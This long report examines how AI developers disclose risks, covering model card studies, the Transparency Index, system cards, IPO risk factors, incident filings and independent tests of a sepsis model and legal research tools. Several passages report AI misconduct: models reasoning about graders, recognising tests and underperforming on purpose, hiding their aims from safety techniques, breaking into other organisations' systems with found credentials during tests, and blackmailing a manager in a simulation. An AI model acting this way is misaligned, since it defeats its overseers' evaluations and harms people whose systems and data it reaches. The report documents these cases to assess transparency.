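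Chakraborti and colleagues also examined a smaller set of models whose size and training data were public (7,902 models according to their abstract, 7,092 according to their tables). In this set, developers who reported test results had about two and a half times the odds of also documenting risks, after allowing for model size, team size, popularity and other differences.

The pattern was different among 789 of these models that had competed on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking. Its six tests covered subjects such as school science, common sense and arithmetic. Models that scored one standard deviation higher had 53 per cent lower odds of having a card that documented risks. That would mean a drop from the average chance of 8.7 per cent to about 4.3 per cent.

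Chakraborti and colleagues conclude that competing on performance alone can undermine accountability. This fits the theory that sellers stress good news, though leaderboards reward developers with attention more often than money. The finding rests on roughly 69 models with any risk documentation. Developers who chase a ranking may also differ in ways the study did not measure, such as how much they enjoy writing documentation. In the leaderboard group, companies were less likely than other developers to document risks, but the difference was not statistically significant in the larger sample. Neither sample gave reliable evidence that developers of medical models documented risks more often than others. The study included only models with public training data, which excluded the leading commercial models, whose developers keep most of their training data secret.

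### Much about capability, little about conditions

In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) drew up 43 requirements from 26 AI ethics guidelines and three documentation schemes, then looked for them in three earlier studies of model cards and in ten cards. Earlier studies had praised five of the ten, and the other five were for models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025.

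All ten cards explained the quality of the data, the training process or the test results. None explained how the developer would keep the model accurate over time or described the factors that affect accuracy, although Mitchell and colleagues' original template has a heading for those factors. Four of the five praised cards assessed the risks of using the model, compared with two of the five trending ones.

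Puhlfürß and colleagues conclude that developers emphasise capability and reliability and neglect explainability, user autonomy and fairness. Rao and colleagues found bias to be the most common risk on cards, but the two studies counted different things. In the catalogue, a statement that a model may be biased counts as a risk mention, even though it does not explain what the developer did about the bias. Ten cards are too few to estimate how common any gap is, but the praised cards were presumably better than most, and they too did not describe the conditions under which accuracy drops.

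### Facts that developers publish elsewhere

A fact missing from a card may be in a technical paper that the card links to. In *ES-Trace*, Xu, Wang and Tan (2026) measured how much difference this makes. In August 2026 they collected the cards of 26 models that write code, then followed the links to papers, dataset descriptions and code repositories, 77 documents in all. They studied ethical sourcing, which includes consent from the people whose data developers used, pay for data workers and energy consumption. This topic only partly overlaps with risk warnings.

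A language model scored each document on 20 topics from 0 to 5, with higher scores for more specific and checkable statements. Its scores matched those of human readers in about 76 per cent of cases. The mean score was 1.77 for the cards alone and 2.82 with the linked documents included, and the share of topics with no information fell from 55 to 34 per cent. Most of the gain came from documents by the same publisher, so an auditor who read only the cards would have wrongly reported that these companies had published nothing on some topics. Other gaps remained even with the linked documents, such as working conditions, where the score rose only from 0.15 to 0.54.

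Reading only the cards can make a trend appear reversed. Xu and colleagues looked for large changes between successive releases in the same model family. They found 14 changes for the worse and 7 for the better in the cards alone, but 7 for the worse and 16 for the better in the full set of documents. The risk sections on Hugging Face could therefore be shrinking partly because developers moved the information to other documents, though this is unlikely to explain tens of thousands of unfilled templates.

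The scores also show which facts reach the card and which stay in the paper.

| Topic | Card alone | With linked documents |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.65 | 4.88 |
| Fairness | 1.15 | 3.15 |
| Privacy and security | 0.77 | 2.58 |
| Contamination, such as test questions in the training data | 0.50 | 2.46 |
| Emissions and pollution | 0.19 | 1.35 |

Developers put most of what they disclose about accuracy on the card but leave most of what they disclose about less flattering topics to other documents. For example, Hugging Face has a field for carbon emissions, and all 26 cards leave it out, although several of the linked papers give a figure that the developer could easily have copied. One would expect this pattern if developers used the card to sell their models, but it could also be habit, since engineers generally compare models by accuracy. Xu and colleagues did not investigate motives.

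The pages that model cards link to can also lack the relevant figure or describe a different model. The card for StarCoder2-15B leads to a paper that reports emissions for two smaller versions of the model, with the figure for this one to follow later. Two cards for older Qwen models from Alibaba link to repositories that now describe newer ones. A hospital's IT department that followed such a link could easily apply a figure to the wrong model.

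### The Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* rates companies on much more than their cards. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities give each company one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies. Of these, 34 concern the data, labour and computing power that went into the model, 30 concern the model itself, including its risks, and 36 concern its distribution and use. The Index discloses that one of the researchers joined Google in October 2025, after the team had settled the scores, and that he then left the project.

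The 13 companies scored 40.69 on average, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM received 95, the highest score in the Index's history. Midjourney, an image-generation company, and xAI, the developer of Grok, each received 14.

The drop from 58 does not mean that companies became less open by that amount, because the researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025 and made several stricter. A disclosure that earned a point in 2024 might not earn one in 2025. They also scored four companies for the first time, and all four scored low. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 per cent to 30 per cent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website. The team had to gather the information itself for six of the 13 companies, and companies that write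 their own reports tend to score higher.

Some of the decline came from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computing power, energy and emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score halved, and the French company Mistral's fell by more than two-thirds. Stricter marking alone is unlikely to explain these drops, because other companies lost only a few points.

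On risk, the Index found that companies usually publish test results but say little about their methods, so outsiders can't repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored near the middle. The researchers suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

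The Index also reports that companies selling mainly to other businesses disclose more. It puts IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon in this group, and all but Amazon placed in the top three, averaging 78. If business model had nothing to do with rank, three of these four would fill the top three places only about 1.4 per cent of the time. The result fits the prediction that buyers with leverage learn more than the public.

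Even so, four companies can't support a general claim about incentives. Amazon is in a middle group that averages 36. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) also records that all four wrote their own reports, while only three of the other nine companies did. The effort put into the reports could therefore account for much of the gap. In 2023, AI21 Labs and Amazon were both well below average. AI21's score jumped seven months later, in the next edition, when the Index first asked companies to submit reports. About half of AI21's points came from information it had not published before. The new reports explain such a sudden change better than business customers do.

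The gap between the four business-focused companies and the rest is widest on the indicators for data, labour and computing power, where the four averaged about five times as many points. A bank may want this information to judge its copyright risk, but can't use it to learn when the model makes mistakes. A company could therefore score well on the Index and still tell deployers little about its model's failures.

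The Index does not seem to have had a 2026 edition. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* was published in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, but its scores refer to models such as Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Grok 3, which their developers have since replaced.

### Recent system cards from the largest developers

The largest developers now publish their safety documents more promptly than they did in early 2025. In April of that year, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, even though it had promised at a summit in Seoul to disclose its models' limitations and inappropriate uses. When the card appeared, an AI governance expert called it meagre, and Fortune noted that Meta's card for Llama 4 was similar in length and detail. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model".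 That exemption should worry deployers, since an integrator trying to keep costs down may well choose a model below the frontier.

Google did better with Gemini 3. As the blog thezvi observed, its card and safety results came out with the model. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published the cards for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra on release day. Meta announced its first safety report for Muse Spark at launch, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

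The documents also cover subjects that a seller might prefer to avoid. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "metagaming", in which the model reasons about how its examiners will grade it. The contents list of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms on them. Both behaviours cast doubt on the developer's own safety results. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) states that the model reached the company's "high risk" threshold before Meta added safeguards, and that Meta released it after judging the remaining risk "moderate or lower".

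In the original card for Fable 5, Anthropic disclosed that it had limited the model's effectiveness on requests to help build leading language models, and that these limits "will not be visible to the user". A customer could have paid for deliberately weaker answers without knowing it, and would probably never have found out if Anthropic had not disclosed the limits. Within two days, the company changed the safeguard to send such requests to one of its Opus models instead. It revised the card to match and recorded the change there.

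This is some evidence, though not strong, against the prediction that developers hide faults which users are unlikely to discover. The admission may have done Anthropic little harm, because its terms already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models, and a hospital or school would have no reason to make such requests. An equally frank statement about errors in everyday office or clinical work would be stronger evidence, because it could put off ordinary customers.

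xAI has the weakest record of the five companies. Besides its score of 14, it received no points for basic information about its model, such as size and architecture, and left the Index team to compile its report. Amazon, Google and OpenAI also received none of those points, so xAI's secrecy about the model itself is not unusual. All of this concerns Grok 3, and xAI may have become more open since.

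A long card can still omit basic facts. Fable 5's card runs to hundreds of pages, but *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Length also discourages readers. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on LessWrong, is by a regular reader of these cards who chose to skim whatever had changed little since the previous three, and Anthropic has since issued two more.

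Most managers will read something shorter than the full card. Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 described the model's level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, as "low" and referred readers to the card for the full assessment. In its brief safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI called the model "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than its predecessor. Six days after release, OpenAI expanded the limitations in the full card, adding that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting, and that readers should also consider the remaining failures and the limits of OpenAI's monitoring. A customer who read only the overview, or who read the card on the first day, would have missed these additions.

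Deployers can act on some of the information in these cards. Anthropic writes in its card for Fable 5.1 that safeguards stop the widely available version from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A hospital whose tool runs on this model could ask the integrator whether notes about dangerous infections ever trigger the safeguards. Google wrote in its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) that it had added information about training data, distribution and intended uses to help developers build responsible applications. That information is useful mainly to the integrator.

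However, the safety reports concentrate on catastrophic risks. Meta's reports cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model, and Google's report has long sections on the weapons and cyberattacks. These risks matter to governments and the public, but a hospital needs to know how often the model leaves an allergy out of a patient's note. The reports' conclusions also may not apply to the hospital's product. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta found the risks acceptable for the model's "deployment within Meta AI", Meta's own assistant, so an integrator that builds on the same model needs its own assessment.

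*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, includes a check of how well developers document their models, because poor documentation shifts the burden of assessing risk from the provider to the institution that adopts the model. A government can spread the cost of such a check over many public bodies, but a single hospital would have to pay for it alone.

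## What developers tell investors and what they tell customers

An auditor can compare what a developer tells investors with what it tells customers. The auditor lists the risks described to investors, then looks for each one where a customer would look. If customers get a vaguer version or nothing, the developer cannot claim that it did not know about the risk, unless it learnt of it after writing the customer documents. The difference may also be innocent because investors and customers need different facts. A shortage of insurance, for example, matters to a shareholder but hardly at all to a school.

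### The penalty for leaving a risk out

American securities law requires a company that offers shares to the public to describe the main "risk factors" in its prospectus. The Jerusalem Post and a blog post for securities lawyers, *AI: Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator's 'Judgment Day'?* (Ervine, 2026), both note that these warnings also help protect the company against later liability. Investors who lose money can sue over an omission, which, as Grossman observed, leads sellers to disclose a great deal.

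Few rules of this kind apply to a chatbot's help page, where a specific admission may put off a customer or give a claimant evidence. A company therefore has an incentive to disclose a problem in its prospectus but leave it off its help page.

Companies that fear omitting a risk may still write warnings too vague to be useful. Ervine searched filings and found a company warning that it might suffer reputational harm if it offered AI products that were "controversial because of their purported or actual impact on human rights". The warning did not name a product or describe a failure. A fair comparison has to consider how specific each disclosure is, as well as whether it exists.

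### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains its preliminary prospectus, on 26 October 2026. The risk factors section is about 69,800 words long and would take more than four and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares this length with 15,600 words for Meta and 50,400 for Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company.

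Parts of the S-1 are much more specific than the sentence Ervine found. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of the company's code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, quotes the company's warning that misaligned behaviour in this internal work could introduce vulnerabilities into its systems or into the training of future models. Anthropic added that its models now evade some safety techniques more skilfully, for example by hiding their aims, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". System cards report these measurements, so the warning matters to anyone who relies on the cards.

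Anthropic mentioned malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure as forms of misuse. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company as also admitting that its most capable models have shown abilities that could help people develop chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons. The company called its safeguards "incomplete" and acknowledged that people had already got around them.

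Anthropic also told investors about actual failures. According to Mills, four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened private data about one person. The company reported no sign that the models had been working towards anything other than the tasks it had set them, or that they had tried to escape supervision.

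A week later Anthropic amended the filing, mainly to add its third-quarter accounts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, found that the amendment also added a risk factor. Anthropic now expected that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy, which it defines as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

One risk factor in Anthropic's IPO filing is that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", as *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) notes. The Transparency Index could only infer that companies worry about this, but here a developer acknowledges the legal risk directly. This disclosure does not show that the risk ever led Anthropic to cut a warning, and the company has continued to publish long system cards and research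 on its models' failures.

### Where else the same facts appear

Most of this was already public. In June 2025, Anthropic published a report on "agentic misalignment" that described a simulation in which an AI system blackmailed a company manager. On 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the prospectus, it published a research post about the four break-ins. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. That assessment is harsher than the reassurance Mills reports from the prospectus, so researchers got a franker account on this subject than investors did. The system cards also cover weapons-related tests and deceptive behaviour at length.

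Ordinary users are more likely to see the help pages. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What’s going on?* explains that Claude "can occasionally" give wrong answers and can produce quotations that look authoritative but have no basis in fact. The warning is plain and easy to find, but "occasionally" is too vague for a hospital to plan around.

Anthropic presents the same fault to engineers as a problem to reduce. Its *Reduce hallucinations* recommends, among other techniques, explicitly allowing Claude to answer "I don't know", which the company says can drastically cut false information. This advice is useful to an integrator, but the hospital still faces whatever errors remain after the integrator applies it, and only a test of the finished product can measure those.

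### Six disclosures traced to users' pages

Ball (2026), in *This Week In AI Docs*, a newsletter on technical documentation, compared what Anthropic tells investors with what it tells customers. She read the risk factors in the company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, and chose six disclosures that would change what a user, a parent or a business customer decides. She left out risks that matter mainly to shareholders, such as insurance and the supply of computing power. She then searched Anthropic's help centre, privacy centre and research pages.

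A disclosure scored 2 if the page for users carried the same specific fact, 1 if users got a weaker version or the fact appeared only on a public research page, and 0 if Ball found it only in the prospectus. One disclosure scored 2, four scored 1 and one scored 0, for a total of 6 out of 12. The one that scored 2 was about hallucination, which, as Ball notes, most AI companies already disclose. The facts least available to users concerned Anthropic's own history.

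Her most telling example concerns underage users. On a help page dated 18 May, Anthropic says it has systems to detect users who may be under 18, emails people whose accounts it disables, and uses an outside company, Yoti, to check ages. According to Ball, Anthropic told investors in the prospectus that minors had got past the system. A school that read only the help page might reasonably assume it needed no checks of its own.

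The dates may explain part of the gap. The page on wrong answers dates from March, and neither help page could have linked to a research post from September. Anthropic may also have learnt of some cases involving minors after May. But a help page is far easier to edit than a prospectus, which Anthropic amended three times in 22 days. Anthropic had a reason under securities law to keep the prospectus current, but it seems to have had no comparable reason to revise the help pages.

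The score depends heavily on the rubric. Ball gave a research post only 1 point even when it contained more detail than the prospectus, because a user who never finds the post learns nothing from it. She acknowledges that Anthropic lost points on two of the six disclosures because of this rule. With full marks for those two, the total would be 8 out of 12. The rule makes sense for a parent looking for advice, but it makes less sense for a bank whose security staff read research posts as part of their work.

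Six items are also very few, and Ball chose and scored them all while testing her own hypothesis that disclosure becomes more specific the further its reader is from the people who bear the risk. Another auditor could have picked six risks that Anthropic explains well on its help pages. Ball did not look for warnings that users receive and investors do not. She discloses that she uses Claude to edit the newsletter and owns no Anthropic shares. The audit is best read as a handful of examples that anyone can check, and its 50 per cent figure should not be taken as an estimate of how much Anthropic tells its users.

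### Disagreement about the prospectus

Mills calls the filing "an unusually candid warning" and writes that no company in modern history has described such extreme dangers when going public. That seems right compared with other prospectuses. She also points to Anthropic's admission that its models' capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures, when shareholders will be pressing it to outdo its competitors.

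Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company played the danger down "quite a lot" to sound like a normal business. In his reading, existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice, and Anthropic treats most alignment problems as prosaic. The sentence that ABC News quotes is in the passive voice, as he says. It begins "Concerns have been raised" and attributes those concerns to people inside the company, other researchers, regulators and others. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, but a reader could not tell from that sentence that he takes the danger so seriously.

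Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, objects that the harms appear only as possible costs to Anthropic. He found one passing mention of over-reliance on AI in the prospectus and none of deskilling, the loss of ability in people who let a system do their work. Anthropic did acknowledge that human oversight can fail under pressure to be productive. One of his examples is a doctor in Poland who became less skilled after relying on an algorithm. Chakravorti runs a register of AI risks and proposes that Anthropic publish a second document about harms to the public, so he has an interest in finding the prospectus inadequate, but anyone with the filing can check his word counts.

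His is the most useful of the three criticisms for deployers. Over-reliance was also rarely mentioned on the model cards that Rao and colleagues studied. It first harms the hospital and its patients, and the developer may never hear about it, so neither sales nor legal exposure gives the developer much reason to write about it. Developers may also think that deployers should manage over-reliance. In either case, comparing what a company tells investors with what it tells customers cannot reveal a risk that it hardly mentions to either.

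### SpaceX and Grok

SpaceX, which owns the Grok developer xAI, also prepared to sell shares in 2026. The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reports that the company told investors of allegations that people had used its AI products to make explicit images without consent and sexualised content involving children. SpaceX warned that it could lose access to some markets because of official inquiries, and said this had already happened.

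The filing also describes two product features in language that could come from an advertisement, while listing them as risks. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* quotes SpaceX's description of the "Spicy" image mode and the "Unhinged" voice mode as designed for output that is "more candid, direct, or less reserved or irreverent". According to Gizmodo, the company said the modes might produce misinformation, exploitative or nonconsensual imagery and infringement of intellectual property, among other things. OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), an incident record with a machine-written summary, reports that SpaceX set aside over $500 million for possible litigation losses.

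There is less evidence about what xAI told customers than about what Anthropic told them. xAI's low score in the Transparency Index suggests sparse public documentation, but the Index covers much more than warnings. SpaceX also had less to reveal, because regulators and journalists were already examining the images. Its filing is better evidence that companies describe a harm in precise terms once it threatens their revenue than that they tell investors about it first.

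Investors aren't necessarily told everything either. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports a complaint from SOC Investment Group that the filing did not mention a post in which Elon Musk said xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up" after staff departures. The complaint concerns the value of the business rather than the safety of Grok, but it shows that a company with a legal duty to describe risks still has considerable discretion over which ones to disclose.

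### AI incidents at listed companies

A company selling shares for the first time thinks carefully about its risks, but most large developers already have shareholders and report to them in annual, quarterly and occasional special filings. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, a study in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) examined whether known AI failures appear in those filings.

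The researchers started with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, which Rao and colleagues also used. They could match 307 of them to 21 companies listed in the United States. Alphabet, Google's parent company, accounted for 86 incidents, Meta for 81, Tesla for 36 and Microsoft for 35. For each incident, they searched the company's filings from the following 12 months and recorded the most specific disclosure they found.

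| Most specific disclosure within a year | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| General risk language about the same technology and the same kind of harm | 84 | 27.4% |
| General risk language matching only one of the two | 194 | 63.2% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Four incidents were therefore identifiable, or seven if the three in the legal category count. Seven is an upper bound because a second coder classified all three differently. After reviewing them, the researchers moved one into the top category, which would make five incidents identifiable. They also read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents that seemed to have no specific disclosure, and found nothing their searches had missed.

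All seven disclosures came from Zillow, General Motors, Meta and Tesla. Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that bought and sold homes by algorithm, and General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving unit. None of the 121 incidents at Alphabet and Microsoft led to a disclosure. Neither did any of the 57 incidents in the sample that involved generative AI errors, the kind most relevant to a note-writing tool.

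Chincholikar and Chawla also found no specific disclosure for the 58 incidents in which the company had only developed the system and someone else had used it. This is weak evidence that developers leave deployers to take the blame, because there were only seven disclosures among all 307 incidents. At that rate, one would expect one or two in a group of 58 even if the company's role made no difference.

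### What counts as material

These numbers do not show that the companies broke any rule. Under American securities law, the test is generally whether a fact is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would be substantially likely to consider it important. For an uncertain event, companies weigh how likely it is against how large its effect would be. The United States imposed no general duty to report AI incidents during the study years.

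Suppose a company with annual revenue of $100 billion pays $1 million to each of ten patients whom its software has harmed. Investors would probably not care about payments totalling 0.01 per cent of revenue unless the cases pointed to a larger problem, but a hospital using the software would want to know after the first patient was harmed.

Materiality also helps explain why Anthropic described its models' break-ins while Alphabet and Microsoft reported none of their incidents specifically. Anthropic's whole business depends on its models, so a serious failure could affect the entire company, whereas Alphabet has advertising revenue and Microsoft sells office software. The documents also differ, because the study covered regular reports rather than prospectuses and excluded private companies, which then included Anthropic.

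The study's database also omits failures that companies kept private. In some of the 307 incidents, the company only hosted someone else's content. The researchers did not search earnings calls, company websites or press releases outside the filings, where some incidents may well appear. They also did not check whether companies wrote the general risk language before or after an incident, so the study can't show that anyone used vague wording to hide a particular event.

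Cybersecurity has a stricter rule: American companies must report a material cyber incident in a special filing. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O’Reilly and colleagues (2025) look to that system for lessons on reporting AI incidents. Investors would learn about more failures under a similar rule for AI. But if companies still had to report only material incidents, a tool that sometimes omits an allergy could go unreported until lawsuits became expensive enough to make the failure material.

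## Independent tests of developers' performance figures

Comparing a company's documents can reveal omissions, but someone outside the company has to measure the product again to check whether the published figures are right. One of the fullest records of such tests is for a model that predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Its errors are easier to count than a language model's because it is much simpler and produces a risk score rather than text.

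### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells electronic health records software, which more than half of American hospitals and health systems used in 2021. Its sepsis model runs inside that software and recalculates each patient's score several times an hour. According to the trade magazine Healthcare Innovation, Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic told customers that the model was highly accurate, but nobody independent had checked that claim. Karandeep Singh, a doctor at the University of Michigan who chaired a committee overseeing machine learning in the university's hospitals, became curious about vendors who disclosed little about how well their tools worked.

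Epic's information sheet gave the model an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not, with a tie counting as half. Random scores would get 0.5, and a model that ranked every such pair correctly would get 1. The curve plots the share of sepsis cases a model catches against the share of other patients it wrongly flags, at every possible alert threshold, so the area under it does not depend on where a hospital sets its alert.

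Singh, Andrew Wong and others tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). They found an area under the curve of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. The lowest figure in Epic's information sheet was 0.76, so the model's advantage over chance was at most half what Epic had reported.

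The team also found that, when set to send an alert at a score of 6 or higher, the model flagged 18 per cent of hospitalisations and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. The other figures in the table can be calculated by arithmetic.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | about 6,100 | about 29,800 | 35,903 |
| Total | about 6,900 | about 31,500 | 38,455 |

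About one in eight of the model's alerts was correct. The model flagged 18 per cent of patients and caught 33 per cent of sepsis cases, whereas flagging the same share at random would have caught about 18 per cent. But an alert helps only if doctors have not already acted, and they gave timely antibiotics to 60 per cent of the sepsis patients the model missed. Doctors treated roughly 870 sepsis patients late. The model flagged 183 of them, about a fifth, and issued some 38 alerts for each one.

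### Why the figures differed

Singh did not think Epic had miscalculated. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, although billing practices vary between hospitals and departments. It dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan team used a clinical definition closer to those of the federal health agencies and left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

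Whether a warning counts as early depends on the definition of sepsis onset. Suppose a patient meets the clinical criteria for sepsis at 6 a.m., but the doctor orders antibiotics only at noon. A high score at 10 a.m. is two hours early if the antibiotic order marks the onset, but four hours late if the clinical criteria do. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already begun treatment.

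A later Michigan study of 77,000 adults measured this effect. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, the model ranked patients correctly 87 per cent of the time with scores from the whole hospital stay, 62 per cent with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53 per cent with only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Doctors order blood cultures when they suspect an infection, so the model had added almost nothing to what they already suspected.

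The use of billing codes may have had a similar effect. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites another outside test of the same version. That test identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and found 0.83, the top of Epic's range. Epic's figure was thus reproducible, but it measured something of little use to a hospital, which buys an early-warning system to learn about patients its doctors have not yet noticed.

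### Epic's reply

According to TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, Epic disputed the study, saying that doctors might have missed those 183 patients without the model. It objected that the researchers had set a low threshold, which produces more false alerts, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital must do before using the model. It added that customers could see the full formula and the accuracy measurements.

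The area under the curve of 0.63 covers every threshold, so the objection about the threshold does not apply to it. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alerts, but the model would have missed even more cases than the 1,709 it did miss. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), which tested the model in two county emergency departments, also used a threshold of 6 because Epic recommended it. It found a median warning time of zero minutes.

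Epic's point about tuning was stronger, as its next version would show. Its claim of transparency also has some merit, since a customer who looked up the definition Epic had used to measure accuracy might have noticed the problem. However, the customer would have needed a statistician to see why the definition mattered, and researchers without a licence could not look it up.

Epic also cited evidence that the model helped patients. It told Wired that a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina had associated the system with a 4 per cent reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. In September, Epic (2021) publicised an independent study that found faster antibiotics and better outcomes. These findings are compatible with the Michigan result, because even a poor predictor can speed up treatment if its alerts prompt nurses to check patients again. The information sheet's figure, however, described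 how well the model predicted sepsis.

### A second version whose figures held up

Epic released a new version of its sepsis algorithm in 2022 and changed its definition of sepsis to match the international consensus. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022), Epic began this work in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper appeared, so the paper's publication can't have prompted it.

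Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.83 to 0.86 for the updated version of its sepsis prediction model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested that version on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems and found 0.82 to 0.92. The researchers learned Epic's figure from two of its employees in a video meeting, so other customers may not have had it in writing.

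All four health systems had tuned the model on their own patients first, so the study does not measure how it performs untuned. On Epic's advice, the researchers also excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. Those patients made up 10 to 30 per cent of the sepsis cases, depending on the health system. Most alerts were still false, with only 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients having sepsis when the threshold was set to catch 60 per cent of cases.

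Dutta and colleagues tested the new version at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. They hid the scores from clinicians so the alerts could not change how doctors treated or recorded patients. They found 0.89, compared with the 0.84 to 0.88 Epic had reported at the three health systems where it developed the model. The results also supported Epic's figures on false alerts. At the setting that catches 60 per cent of cases, Epic had reported that 14 to 20 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis, and Dutta and colleagues found 20 per cent.

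These favourable results apply only to hospitals that have switched to the new version. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations using it and more than 100 still using the old one.

*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) examines a sepsis model used in two children's emergency departments, with 331,061 visits after the model's introduction. Once the researchers accounted for the alert threshold and when alerts reached nurses, the model performed worse than the vendor had reported. Even so, children received their first intravenous fluids about 17 minutes sooner than before. The hospitals had adapted the model to their own routines and may have been right to keep it, but they could not have predicted its accuracy from the vendor's figure.

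### Legal research tools

Sellers of legal research software made bolder promises than Epic. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought for $650 million, said its product "does not make up facts". The companies relied on retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a legal database and a language model writes an answer from the search results. An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw database, said this reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

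Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 legal questions to three of these tools. They registered the questions publicly beforehand so they could not later pick the ones that made the products look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 depended on a particular court or recent changes in the law, 30 were about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

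Legal experts graded every answer by hand. They called an answer hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. They called it incomplete if the tool refused to respond or gave no authority for its main claims. Another grader, who had seen only the written instructions, marked a sample of 48 answers and agreed with the first grades 85 per cent of the time.

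| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis) | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| AI-Assisted Research (Westlaw) | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | about 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, the general-purpose model that the researchers used for comparison, so the sellers' method did help. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave each answer more room for a mistake. But the mistakes were serious, and several of Westlaw's answers gave the opposite of what a court had decided.

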